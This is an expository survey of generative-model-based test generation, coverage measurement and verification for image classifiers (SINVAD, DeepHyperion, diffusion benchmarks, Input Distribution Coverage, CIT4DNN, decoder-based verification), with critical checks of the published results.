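1. It calculates obj2, using a single code drawn from the VAE, and then obj.
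2. It moves the pixels a small step in the direction that increases obj (gradient ascent), within DeepXplore's rules on permitted changes.
3. If the networks now disagree about the image, it applies the DAIV threshold. An image that passes becomes a test. Otherwise the generator returns to step 1, for at most 30 rounds.

Dola and colleagues compared the new objective with ordinary DeepXplore followed by the same DAIV check, using 200 seeds from each dataset and the same eight networks as before. The new objective produced 5.6 times as many valid tests on MNIST. On SVHN it produced about 1.7 times as many (141 against 85), which they report as "1.6 times more". The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes.

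Most of the time saving was on MNIST. Dividing the published running times by the numbers of valid tests shows that the time per valid test fell from 9.7 to 1.5 minutes on MNIST, but only from 3.9 to 3.0 minutes on SVHN. (Calculated this way, the overall times are slightly longer than the reported averages.) The gain was largest on three of the MNIST networks, where ordinary DeepXplore found only seven valid tests in total, compared with 139 under the new objective. On the fourth, the numbers were 29 and 52.

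"Valid" here means that the VAE accepted the image, and the search tried to raise that same VAE's probability. No people judged these tests. DAIV accepted all the MNIST images that people found invalid in Riccio and Tonella's study, so a search that raises DAIV's score may well produce more such images. Dola and colleagues also tried a range of values for λ and kept the best, which slightly favours the new method.

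The method needs a data model with reliable probabilities. Dola and colleagues chose MNIST and SVHN partly because a VAE trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles can give higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own pictures. With such a VAE, the extra term could push the search away from the training data. They tested the method only with DeepXplore, and it isn't easy to extend to generators that don't use gradients.

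### Searching the latent space

A generator can also leave the pixels alone and change the latent code instead. SINVAD, which Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, describe in full, does this with a VAE:

1. It encodes a seed image. For MNIST, the code has 400 numbers.
2. It makes a population of codes by adding random noise to the seed's code.
3. It decodes each code and runs the network on the resulting image. If the label is unchanged, the code's score is infinite. Otherwise, the score is the distance between the code and the seed's code.
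4. It keeps the codes with the lowest scores, combines pairs of them, adds a little noise and resets some of the numbers to the seed's values. Then it returns to step 3.

The result is an image near the seed that the network labels differently. Kang and colleagues also searched directly on the pixels, which produced digits covered in noise or images of pure noise.

To test whether the latent space matches human perception, Kang and colleagues asked about 300 people per dataset to rate images of digits and letters. Each image lay near the network's boundary between two classes, and people rated its resemblance to each class from 1 to 5. They compared SINVAD with two standard attacks that make small changes to pixels. SINVAD's image was the most confusing of those made from the same seed for 55% of the digits and 58% of the letters. The two ratings for SINVAD's images added up to about as much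 as those for real images, so people weren't simply rejecting them as meaningless.

Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that SINVAD stays among realistic images, where the search can't change the network's label without also changing what the image shows. This is consistent with Riccio and Tonella's finding that many of SINVAD's valid images no longer showed the seed's digit. Such changes are a drawback for a tester looking for errors, because the network's answer can't be clearly wrong if people can't decide whether an image is a 7 or a 9.

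SINVAD can still locate weak spots without anyone labelling its images. Kang and colleagues counted how often the search could turn an image of one class into one that the network assigned to another. They retrained the network with some labels deliberately mixed up between two classes, such as 2 and 5. With up to 10% of the labels mixed, the search's success rate correlated at 0.88 with the proportion mixed, compared with 0.53 for the error rate on the ordinary test set. For small ImageNet pictures, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.45.

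All of this depends on how well the VAE can represent the data. A classifier for ten ImageNet classes correctly labelled 67.4% of the original test images, 59.5% after a large VAE had encoded and decoded them, and only 32.6% after a simple VAE had done so. A tester can run this check on a generative model before using it, since the check needs only the existing labelled test set.

The Feature Perturbations method from *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) instead of a VAE. A GAN has a generator, which turns random codes into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. Training improves both together until the generator's images are hard to distinguish from real ones. Many GANs are conditional, meaning the user also specifies the class to generate.

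Changing a whole code at once can alter several things in the image, so you can't tell from a failure which change caused it. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, a tool that changes one number at a time in StyleGAN, a type of GAN in which a single number often controls a single visible feature. Detect uses gradients to find the numbers that most affect the network's score for a class, then changes each one and generates the image again. It uses a vision-language model to judge whether the changed feature matters to the task.

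Suppose the task is to detect glasses. If a change in skin colour or sunlight greatly alters the network's score, Detect reports a fault, because the correct answer should be the same. If the change affects the glasses themselves, Detect adjusts it until the label flips and has the vision-language model label the new image. This gives the tester an oracle without human labelling, but it relies on the vision-language model's judgement and on being able to change one feature without changing others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this separation is imperfect, so altering the glasses may also slightly change the eyebrows.

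### Editing an explicit model of the input

Some inputs have a structure that a programmer can describe directly, like the curves of the digits that DeepJanus edits. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) describes how DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar inputs on which the network behaves differently, and tries to keep the pairs far apart. The pairs map the network's "frontier of behaviours", the places where a small change alters the outcome. A developer can see from them whether the network starts failing while the digits are still easy to read.

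*DeepHyperion* (2021) organises the search around features that a person chooses, such as how bold a digit's strokes are and how many breaks they have. These features form the axes of a map, which the tool divides into cells. It generates valid seed inputs, measures their features and places each one in its cell. It then varies these inputs, and whenever two inputs fall in the same cell, it keeps the one on which the network does worse. The map might show that a classifier works well on bold digits but fails on thin, broken ones.

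These tools need no generative model, but they work well only when the description can represent the data well. In Riccio and Tonella's study, DeepJanus did well on MNIST but badly on SVHN, because a few curves can't represent a photograph of a house number. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* describes such tools as limited to simple or well-structured inputs. A driving simulator can considerably widen the range of inputs they handle, since its settings for roads and traffic already form an explicit model.

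### Comparing VAEs, GANs and diffusion models

Published generators differ in both their generative models and their search methods, so their results don't show which kind of model works best. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compares VAEs, GANs and diffusion models using the same search method for each. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise that its developers have added to real images. It then generates a new image by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps.

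The benchmark had five tasks: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, ImageNet pictures of teddy bears, and ImageNet pictures of pizza. Each model supplied 100 starting images per task. The search used those the classifier labelled correctly and ran for up to 250 rounds of 25 codes each. A code's score was the classifier's confidence in the expected label minus its highest confidence in any other, so a negative score meant an error. When a round brought no improvement, the search doubled the size of its random changes. It kept the codes within the range observed during the generative model's training.

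Two people looked at each image that the classifier got wrong, and an image counts as valid only if both thought it was. In all, 364 people took part. The table gives the results for the larger of two initial step sizes.

| Task | Model | Reported errors | Valid | Valid and label kept | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 73 | 36 | 0.3 ms |
| MNIST | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 | 0.7 ms |
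| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 | 961 ms |
| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 26 | 8 | 4 ms |
| SVHN | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 | 2 ms |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 | 1,213 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 12 | 4 | 3 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 | 2 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 | 1,903 ms |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 | 9 | 12 ms |
| Teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 71 | 23 | 21 ms |
| Teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 | 1,946 ms |
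| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 20 | 15 | 12 ms |
| Pizza | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 | 21 ms |
| Pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 | 1,946 ms |

GANs produced the most usable tests for digits, and diffusion models produced the most for photographs. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model produced 37 usable tests, about seven times the GAN's five. The paper's text gives the ratio as up to 32 times, which doesn't match its own counts. The VAEs did poorly on ImageNet mainly because the classifier initially recognised only 14 of their teddy bear images and 25 of their pizza images.

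Even with the best model for each task, many reported errors were false. The share of real errors ranged from 18% on SVHN to 86% for pizza. People therefore still need to check a sample of the results when a generative model produces the tests.

Diffusion models are much slower. On CIFAR-10, the search needed about 14 rounds of 25 images per error, or about 11 minutes if the model generates images one at a time. Since 37 of the 87 reported errors were real, each usable test took about 26 minutes. The GAN needed about 15 seconds per usable test, but people had to check roughly 14 reported errors to find one, compared with two or three for the diffusion model. The better choice depends on whether computing time or people's time is scarcer.

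Training times vary just as widely. The VAE for MNIST took six minutes to train, while the GAN for ImageNet took 15 days. Maryam and colleagues made their diffusion models by taking Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public model that generates images from text descriptions, and training it further on each dataset. For ImageNet this took only 30 minutes, because they covered just two classes. Stable Diffusion had already learned from many other images, which makes the comparison less even and may account for some of the diffusion models' advantage on photographs.

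Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps made the tests less valid across all the models. With smaller steps, the models often found far fewer errors. On MNIST, for example, the VAE found four instead of 99. The diffusion model on SVHN was an exception and produced 15 usable tests at the smaller step size and four at the larger one. It's worth trying both sizes on a small batch before a long run.

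### Moving codes towards the average

StyleGAN has a setting called truncation that moves each code *w* towards the average code *w̄*:

*w*′ = *w̄* + ψ(*w* − *w̄*)

When ψ = 1, the code stays the same. As ψ falls towards 0, every image looks more like the average one, and images usually become more realistic and less varied. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured how lowering ψ affects tests for three small image classifiers.

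Their main search method mixes the code of an image with the code of a rival class that the classifier considers likely. It uses binary search to find the smallest mixing weight that changes the predicted label. Another method lowers ψ in steps, without mixing, until the predicted label changes. For each setting, they collected 25 images that changed the predicted label and asked two people whether each was a valid example of its original class, which tested both validity and label preservation.

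On MNIST, people accepted 11 of the 25 images without truncation and 20 with ψ = 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the number rose from 13 to 17. The images also became more alike. On MNIST, their average visual difference from one another fell from 0.194 to 0.152 on a standard scale. With ψ = 0.5, people accepted 17 of the MNIST images, but with so few images, the difference between 17 and 20 could easily be due to chance. On Fashion-MNIST, people accepted at least 23 of the 25 images at every fixed setting, so truncation could not help much.

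Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ only as far as each starting code needed. On MNIST, this took about 11 starting codes per accepted test (161 codes for 15 tests), compared with about 23 at a fixed ψ of 0.6 and about 46 without truncation. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive method was less efficient than a fixed ψ of 0.6, using 255 codes for 13 accepted tests compared with 158 for 17.

### Steering a diffusion model

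Random changes to a diffusion model's code are an inefficient way to find errors when every image takes seconds to generate. HyNeA, the tool from *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, uses gradients to decide what to change:

1. The diffusion model generates an image from noise, and HyNeA checks that the network under test finds the intended object in it.
2. HyNeA attaches a trainable copy of part of the diffusion model. The connections start at zero, so at first the copy has no effect.
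3. It calculates a loss with two terms. One measures how far the pixels have moved from the first image, and the other is large until the network gives a chosen wrong label.
4. It works out how the copy's parameters affect this loss, tracing the effect back through the network and every step of noise removal. It adjusts the parameters slightly and generates the image again.

HyNeA repeats the last two steps until the network makes an error. The original diffusion model stays fixed, which helps keep the images realistic, and the tester doesn't need to supply examples of failures.

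On ten ImageNet classes, HyNeA ran the network under test about 17 to 25 times per error found, depending on the network. Mimicry, which mixes StyleGAN codes, needed about 2,500 runs, and GIFTbench, the diffusion search from Maryam and colleagues' benchmark, needed 280 to 700. The difference in time was smaller because HyNeA backpropagates the loss through the diffusion model, which is slow. HyNeA took 64 to 98 seconds per error, Mimicry 109 to 121 and GIFTbench 190 to 213.

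Twenty people judged whether the images still showed the original class. On average, they said yes for 79% of HyNeA's images, 29% of Mimicry's and 46% of GIFTbench's. HyNeA's lead over GIFTbench is much less certain than its lead over Mimicry, because only four images came from GIFTbench, while HyNeA and Mimicry were compared on 20 each. In the larger benchmark, 86% of the diffusion model's valid pizza images and 56% of its valid teddy bear images kept their label.

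### Choosing a method

The form of the data narrows the choice of method. If a programmer can describe the inputs with curves or simulator settings, editing that description is usually the simplest option and gives the tester direct control over what changes. For small, simple images with tens of thousands of examples, a VAE or GAN takes little compute to train and is fast enough for a long search. For varied photographs, the benchmark results support using a diffusion model pretrained on a large collection, provided the tester can wait several minutes for each test.

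HyNeA, Detect and the objective with the VAE term normally need gradients, which a tester can't calculate for a network that a supplier offers only as an online service. SINVAD, DeepJanus, DeepHyperion and the benchmark's search need only the network's outputs. A tester who already uses DeepXplore and has a VAE can add the VAE term with little work, but should have people check the results, which so far have been assessed only with the VAE.

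The tester must also consider how to decide whether an output is wrong. If the seed's label is the only oracle, a method that often changes the input's true class will produce mostly false reports. A change of class matters less if the tester can use disagreement among several networks for the same task as the oracle, as DeepXplore originally did. Detect suits cases where someone can say which features shouldn't affect the answer. If nobody can label the generated images, the tester can still use SINVAD's success rates to find pairs of classes that need more real test data.

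### When the generator and the network share a gap

The main objection to these methods is that the generative model often learns from the same data as the network. Kang and colleagues give the example of a face recognition dataset with few faces from one ethnic group. The network will probably do badly on those faces, but a VAE trained on the same pictures will rarely generate them, so the tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. In Maryam and colleagues' benchmark, the VAEs and GANs learned from the same training set as the classifier, which made the comparison fair but also meant that any gaps in the classifier's data were in theirs too.

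Suppose 0.1% of the photographs used to train a sign-reading network show wet nights. If the generator reproduces that share, 1,000 random images will include about one wet night. A search for errors may find more wet nights, but only if the generator can produce convincing ones after seeing so few. If the training data contains none, the generator may be unable to produce them, and a VAE-based validator might reject real ones. Truncation makes the problem worse because it moves every code towards the average.

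The tests are useful despite this objection. In the benchmark, generators trained on the classifiers' own data produced images that people recognised and the classifiers got wrong. Such tests can reveal errors on new images that resemble the training data, but finding no errors is little evidence of how a classifier handles kinds of input that the data lacks.

One remedy is to use a generator trained on other data. A tester could use a general image model to generate road signs on wet nights even if the mapping company never photographed any. People would have to check that the signs are correct and the rain looks plausible, because the general model may also have gaps. Training it further on the sign reader's photographs could also bring back the original gap. If the data includes a few hundred photographs of wet nights, testers could instead train a conditional generator with the weather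 and time of day as labels, then generate as many images of wet nights as of dry days. This corrects the proportions, but the few hundred originals limit how varied the generated images can be.

An explicit model avoids part of the problem because a person sets its ranges. A DeepHyperion map can include a cell for very thin digits even if the training set has none, and the empty cell shows the tester which inputs to look for. Some cells stay empty because no valid input has their combination of features. The map also can't cover a feature that nobody thought to include.

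New data from the vans is the most direct way to find unexpected gaps. The tester can encode and decode each new photograph with the VAE, as Kang and colleagues did with their test images, and look at those that come out badly distorted. Some will just be blurred or unusually detailed. Others may show a kind of sign or weather that the generator can't reproduce. People can label those photographs and add them directly to the test set.

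## Measuring how much of the distribution has been tested or verified

Even if all 10,000 images in a test set are valid, almost all of them may be upright digits drawn with a thick pen. Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, may not reveal this lack of variety. Testers can instead divide a model of the training distribution into parts and count how many the tests reach. Verification tools can prove that a network meets a requirement on every input in a region, if someone can describe the region.

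### Input Distribution Coverage

Dola (2023), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, presents Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), which divides up the latent space of a VAE. It works in four steps:

1. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, a program that flags inputs unlike the training data, removes unsuitable tests.
2. The VAE's encoder turns each remaining test into a code, for which IDC uses only the means and not the spreads.
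3. IDC cuts each dimension into intervals that are equally probable under the standard bell curve.
4. For every group of *t* dimensions, IDC records which combination of intervals each test falls into.

The coverage is the number of different combinations recorded, divided by the number possible.

The last step comes from combinatorial interaction testing, a method for ordinary software. A program with ten settings and five values for each has 5^10, or nearly ten million, configurations. Testers who expect most faults to depend on only two or three settings can instead cover every pair or triple of values, which takes far fewer tests.

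One of Dola's VAEs for MNIST has nine useful dimensions. With 20 intervals in each and *t* = 3, there are 84 ways to choose three dimensions and 20³ = 8,000 combinations of intervals for each choice:

84 × 8,000 = 672,000

Covering every combination of all nine dimensions would require reaching 20^9 cells, or 512 billion. Each image covers one combination for each of the 84 groups of three dimensions, so full 3-way coverage takes at least 8,000 images.

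Under the bell curve, each 3-way combination has a probability of 1 in 8,000. If a network fails on every image in one of them, a test set that covers every combination will contain a failure. The test set can miss the fault if the network fails on only some of those images or if the fault depends on four dimensions. Any four dimensions have 160,000 combinations, and 15,000 tests cover at most 9% of them. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) likewise concludes that distribution-aware testing finds more meaningful faults but can't give a deterministic guarantee of safety. By the 3/*n* rule, about 24,000 random tests without a failure would support an upper limit of 1 in 8,000 on the total failure rate, wherever the failures are.

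### Filters and unused dimensions

IDC needs the OOD detector because an encoder returns a code for any image, even random noise. Dola credits Byun and colleagues with first proposing to measure coverage in a VAE's latent space, but criticises their method for counting invalid inputs and for trying to cover every full cell.

The detector accounts for nearly all of IDC's running time. For 10,000 MNIST images, Dola's most accurate detector took about 2.3 hours and the other steps about five seconds. The result also depends on the detector. Three detectors accepted 1,628, 1,686 and 1,845 of the same 2,000 altered CIFAR-10 images.

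A VAE may also leave some of its dimensions unused. It then gives almost every image a mean near zero in those dimensions, so most of the 20 intervals stay empty however varied the images are. IDC drops a dimension if the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between its codes and the standard normal distribution is less than about 0.01. One of the VAEs for Fashion-MNIST had 16 dimensions but used only four.

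### Reading a coverage percentage

Even a perfectly representative test set has coverage well below 100% unless it is very large. If the codes follow the bell curve exactly, 10,000 random images should cover

1 − (1 − 1/8,000)^10,000 ≈ 71%

of the 3-way combinations. Reaching all 672,000 would take about 8,000 × ln(672,000), or 107,000, random images. In Dola's experiment it took about 100,000.

With another VAE, the 10,000 MNIST test images covered 59% of the combinations. Those images come from the same source as the training data, so the 12-point shortfall probably reflects codes that don't quite follow the bell curve. The shortfall is weak evidence that the test images lack any kind of digit. Coverage in Dola's experiments also varied with the choice of VAE, so a tester can't compare percentages from different VAEs.

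To check whether IDC depends on the variety of tests or just their number, Dola used dSprites, a collection of 737,280 images of simple white shapes, each labeled with its shape, size, rotation and position. With only two of the six sizes in the test set, the median coverage was 60.6%. Adding about 12,300 images of a third size raised it to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 images of the first two sizes raised it to only 63.2%. New features raised coverage more than extra images of features already in the test set in 585 of 750 comparisons. The main exception was rotation, partly because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

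Dola's evidence that IDC predicts errors is much weaker. Dola started with the test images in the first interval of one dimension, then added those in the second, and so on up to the twentieth. At each stage, Dola measured coverage and counted the images a network got wrong. The rank correlation between coverage and the number of errors was at least 0.99. But neither number can fall as a test set grows, so adding the images in almost any order would produce a high correlation. The experiment doesn't show that coverage predicts errors any better than the number of tests does.

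### Predicting how many faults a test set will find

*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to predict from a test set's coverage score what share of a network's faults the set will detect. The method takes the training images that the network gets wrong, groups them by visual similarity, and treats each group as one fault. A set of images detects a fault if it includes at least one image from that group. The method then takes many random samples of different sizes from the training set, measures each sample's coverage and the share of faults it detects, and fits a curve to the results. A tester can use the curve to make a prediction for a new test set before anyone labels it.

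They tried this with eight pairs of network and dataset, using IDC and three other scores. Two of these are forms of surprise coverage, which measures how unusual each test's neuron activations are compared with those for the training data, divides the range of surprise values into intervals, and counts how many intervals the tests reach. The third is the mutation score, which measures how many slightly altered copies of the network, called mutants, the tests can distinguish from the original.

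The mutation score best predicted the share of faults a test set would detect, with a typical error of 9 percentage points, compared with 17 for distance-based surprise coverage and 18 for IDC. The curve relating scores to the share of faults detected also differed greatly between networks and was usually far from a straight line, so 60% coverage doesn't mean that a test set detects 60% of the faults.

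A test set can have a high mutation score even if it lacks a whole kind of input. Dola split the MNIST test images into digits that lean left and digits that lean right. The left-leaning digits alone had a mutation score of 100%, the same as the full test set, but their IDC coverage was 36%, compared with 59% for the full set. Some of that drop comes from having fewer images. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues drew their samples at random, so few would have lacked a whole kind of image, and their comparison is weak evidence of which score better reveals such a gap.

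Their method also assumes that the training and test sets have similar distributions, so it can't count faults on kinds of input that the training set lacks.

### Why the codes lie in a shell

The standard bell curve is highest at zero in every dimension, so the most probable code is at the origin. But in a space with many dimensions, random codes are almost never close to the origin. The squared distance from the origin is the sum of the squared coordinates, and each squared coordinate averages 1. With nine dimensions, the squared distance averages 9, so a typical code is about 3 units from the origin.

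More precisely, the probability density of the distance *r* in *k* dimensions is proportional to

*r*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*r*²/2)

The first factor grows with the radius because a larger sphere has more surface area, while the second shrinks because each individual code becomes less probable. Their product peaks at a radius of √(*k* − 1), which is about 2.8 for nine dimensions.

This curve is called the chi distribution. In nine dimensions, 99% of codes lie between about 1.3 and 4.9 units from the origin, with 0.5% closer and 0.5% farther away. Only 0.06% lie within one unit, compared with 68% in one dimension. In 100 dimensions, the 99% range is 8.2 to 11.8, so nearly all codes lie in a thin shell and almost none are near the origin.

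The shell determines which combinations of intervals IDC counts. The tester chooses how much of the distribution the shell includes. Dola chose 99.99%. IDC ignores codes outside the shell. A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, finds which combinations are possible inside the shell. In the nine-dimensional example, all 672,000 are possible.

### Generating rare inputs with CIT4DNN

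CIT4DNN, a test generator from the same dissertation, uses the shell to choose how common or rare its tests will be:

1. It converts the chosen part of the distribution into a range of distances from the origin.
2. It builds a table in which each row assigns one interval to every dimension. The solver checks that each row's box of codes overlaps the shell, and CIT4DNN adds rows until they include every possible 3-way combination.
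3. It draws a random code from each box. If the code is outside the shell, the solver finds another in the same box that is inside it.
4. The decoder turns the codes into images.

In Dola's two-dimensional illustration, the shell lies between 2.90 and 3.26 units from the origin. One row requires the first coordinate to be between −0.67 and 0 and the second to be above 0.67. If the random code is closer to the origin than the shell, the solver can replace it with (−0.2, 3), which is 3.01 units from the origin.

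The table depends only on the number of dimensions, the intervals and the shell, so testers can reuse it with any decoder that has the same number of dimensions. They can also shuffle its columns to get new tests with the same coverage, because every dimension has the same intervals.

Dola defined the common region as 99% of the distribution and the rarest region as the part between 99.99% and 99.9999%. In nine dimensions, the rarest region consists of two thin shells, one about 0.44 to 0.75 units from the origin and the other about 5.95 to 6.8. Codes in the inner shell are rare only because there is so little space near the origin, and they probably decode to fairly average digits, so the unusual images should come from the outer shell.

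Only about one random code in 10,000 falls in the rarest region. On MNIST, a random search generated 1.5 billion codes in an hour, and the 158,000 that fell in this region covered 88% of the 3-way combinations. CIT4DNN covered all the combinations with about 16,000 tests in 74 seconds. Its advantage was smaller in the common region, where it took 15 seconds and random search took 137.

### Whether rare inputs cause more faults

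Dola counted faults on three image datasets labelled with classes and two labelled with numbers. The two numerical datasets are TaxiNet, where a network estimates an aircraft's heading from pictures of a runway, and Udacity, where a network estimates a steering angle from pictures from a driving simulator. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Common region: faults / tests | Share | Rarest region: faults / tests | Share |
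|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 768 / 14,658 | 5.2% | 3,145 / 16,073 | 19.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4,341 / 17,777 | 24.4% | 4,953 / 18,366 | 27.0% |
| SVHN | 5,537 / 29,702 | 18.6% | 7,320 / 29,717 | 24.6% |
| TaxiNet | 1,739 / 13,504 | 12.9% | 2,626 / 15,446 | 17.0% |
| Udacity | 1,567 / 26,028 | 6.0% | 1,559 / 26,071 | 6.0% |

Dola concludes that faults become denser as inputs become rarer. The counts support this for four of the datasets, although the increase is large only on MNIST.

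However, CIT4DNN's images have no labels, so Dola counted a fault in this experiment when two networks chose different classes for the same image. For the numerical tasks, the two answers had to have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the output range. As with DeepXplore's original oracle, a disagreement about the class is a clear error only if the image clearly shows one class.

The networks' accuracy suggests that many of the generated images are unclear even in the common region. The two MNIST networks misclassified 0.95% and 1.47% of the real test images. Two networks can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so they disagreed on at most 2.4% of the real images, less than half the 5.2% for generated images. The same calculation gives a maximum disagreement of 14.2% for Fashion-MNIST and 8.3% for SVHN, also well below the shares in the table. The generated images are evidently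 harder than real ones, less clear, or both.

This problem is likely to be worse in the rarest region. If the codes of MNIST's 60,000 training images follow the bell curve, only about six fall there, so the decoder had almost no examples to learn from in that region. Dola checked the realism of CIT4DNN's images with several automated scores and by eye, but only in the common region. The rise on MNIST could therefore come from networks that fail on rare digits, from a decoder that produces unreadable ones, or from both. People could settle this by labelling a few hundred images from each region.

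The Udacity result is also hard to interpret. Rare road scenes may be no harder for these networks, or the VAE's decoder may produce too narrow a range of scenes to include the rare ones. The VAE was poor. In one check, only 27% of the real test pictures had a generated picture close to them, compared with 75% for MNIST.

Counts of failing images also don't show how many different weaknesses a network has. In a comparison on MNIST, SINVAD found 842 disagreements in five hours, while CIT4DNN found 671 using one table and 1,339 after Dola shuffled the columns and ran it again. Doubling the number of tests would be expected to double the count, whether or not the second run found new kinds of error. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) also objects that CIT4DNN targets rare inputs, which may not expose a network's weaknesses.

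Even if every disagreement were a real error, the rarest region would add only about two failures per 100,000 inputs, because it contains about 0.01% of the distribution and disagreements occur on 19.6% of it. Testing rare inputs is worthwhile mainly when a failure on one would be especially harmful, or when they may be more common in use than in the training data.

### Placing a decoder before the network

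Tests that cover combinations of intervals still leave inputs between them untested. A verifier tries to prove that a network meets a requirement on every input in a region, including those between the tests. A falsifier only searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the requirement. If the region is the whole input space, both have to consider inputs that look like static.

Toledo and colleagues call their solution distribution-based falsification and verification (DFV). They attach a decoder *D* to the front of the network *N*, so that the tool searches over codes instead of pixels. For a requirement φ on the network's output, the tool tries to prove or disprove

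for every code *z* in the region, φ( *N*( *D*(*z*) ) ) holds

Any counterexample is then an image that the decoder can generate. The verifier and the network need no changes, because *D* and *N* together form a larger network.

They tested this on a small Fashion-MNIST classifier with 20 requirements. One requirement was that the classifier must rank "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it labels an image a sneaker. They ran four falsifiers and three verifiers five times on each requirement, with and without a decoder. The decoder had a two-dimensional latent space and a single hidden layer of 24 neurons, because some verifiers couldn't handle anything much more complex.

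A larger VAE encoded and decoded each counterexample 100 times, and the average similarity between the original and the results was used to measure how closely the counterexample resembled the data. The median similarity was below 0.1 without the decoder and above 0.6 with it. The falsifiers' counterexamples looked like static without the decoder, but with it most looked at least somewhat like clothing, and some were clearly boots, trousers or sandals.

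Counterexamples from DFV tended to get higher similarity scores than real test images, so the score does not measure validity. The higher scores are probably because one VAE can easily reconstruct the smooth images another produces. Toledo and colleagues themselves judged the images and left a study with other people to future work.

The tools found fewer counterexamples with the decoder. For example, one falsifier found 85 in its 100 runs without the decoder and 71 with it. No verifier proved any requirement on the original network, but the verifier nnenum proved 25 problems with the decoder. Each requirement was run five times, so the 25 are probably runs and could cover as few as five requirements. On the original network, nnenum had numerical errors that stopped it on many problems, so the decoder may have helped partly by avoiding those errors.

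A larger test used DroNet, which steers a small drone using its camera. A typical requirement was that the drone shouldn't turn sharply when the network predicts a low probability of collision. A falsifier found violations in all 50 runs without a decoder, in 28 with a VAE's decoder, and in nine with a GAN's generator. The networks were too large for verifiers, so the 41 GAN runs without a violation don't prove that the network met the requirements. The falsifier may have missed a counterexample.

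### How much of the distribution a radius covers

A verifier needs a bounded region, but the bell curve is unbounded. Toledo and colleagues therefore consider a ball of radius *c* around the origin, and state that *c* = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution. That figure is correct only in one dimension, where it is the probability that a number falls within five standard deviations of its mean. Coverage is lower in larger latent spaces, because most codes lie in a shell that moves outwards as dimensions are added. With 100 dimensions, the shell is about 10 units from the origin, so a ball of radius 5 contains almost none of the distribution.

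The tools in the experiments can't handle a ball, so DFV uses the cube that encloses it, in which every coordinate lies between −*c* and *c*. If *a* is the probability that one coordinate is in that range, the probability that all *k* are is *a*^*k*. For *c* = 3, *a* is 0.9973, so with 512 coordinates the probability is 0.9973^512, or about 0.25.

| Dimensions | Ball, radius 5 | Cube, half-width 3 | Cube, half-width 5 |
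|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99994% | 99.7% | 99.99994% |
| 2 | 99.9996% | 99.5% | 99.9999% |
| 9 | 99.7% | 97.6% | 99.9995% |
| 100 | about 10^-13 % | 76% | 99.99% |
| 512 | practically 0% | 25% | 99.97% |

The mistake has little effect on the published proofs, which used a cube of half-width 3 in two dimensions and so covered 99.5% of the codes. It would matter if someone used the same half-width with a 512-dimensional decoder, the size used for DroNet, and assumed that the cube contained nearly all the codes. In 512 dimensions, the cube needs a half-width of about 4.3 to contain 99% of them.

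Most of a larger cube's volume is far outside the shell. In 100 dimensions, a point chosen uniformly from a cube of half-width 3 is typically about 17 units from the origin, while 99% of codes drawn from the bell curve are between 8.2 and 11.8 units from it. A falsifier may therefore find a counterexample among codes that the decoder was never trained to decode. A verifier has to prove the requirement for these codes too, and may fail because of images that the VAE would almost never generate. A tester can at least calculate each counterexample's distance from the origin and set aside those outside the shell.

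### What a proof over a learned model covers

A completed DFV proof covers infinitely many images, including all those between any two tests, which no finite test set can do. But the proof applies only to images that the decoder generates from codes in the chosen region.

Real images almost never exactly match the images a decoder generates. If the decoder has a two-dimensional latent space, its images form a two-dimensional surface within the 784-dimensional space of Fashion-MNIST images. A photograph of a real shoe may lie close to that surface, but its pixels will almost certainly differ a little from those of every generated image. So the proof doesn't rule out a violation on the photograph, even though 99.5% of the decoder's codes are in the verified region.

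The result can also depend on the decoder. Toledo and colleagues tested the same 20 requirements with 90 VAEs and one falsifier. The falsifier found counterexamples in 866 to 1,306 of 1,500 runs, depending on the number of latent dimensions. VAEs with more layers generally produced fewer counterexamples, perhaps because they generated a narrower range of images. A tester could therefore make a requirement easier to prove by choosing a decoder that does not generate the difficult images. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that useful proofs will require further work to guarantee that the generative model represents the data faithfully.

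*VeriFlow* (2024) replaces the VAE with a flow model, a generative network whose steps can all be reversed. A flow can give every image a code, so it isn't limited to a thin surface in the space of images as a VAE is, but the verifier still covers only a chosen region. *VeriFlow* searched for images that a digit classifier labelled with too much confidence. The counterexamples found with the flow were odd but recognisable digits, while those found without it looked like static.

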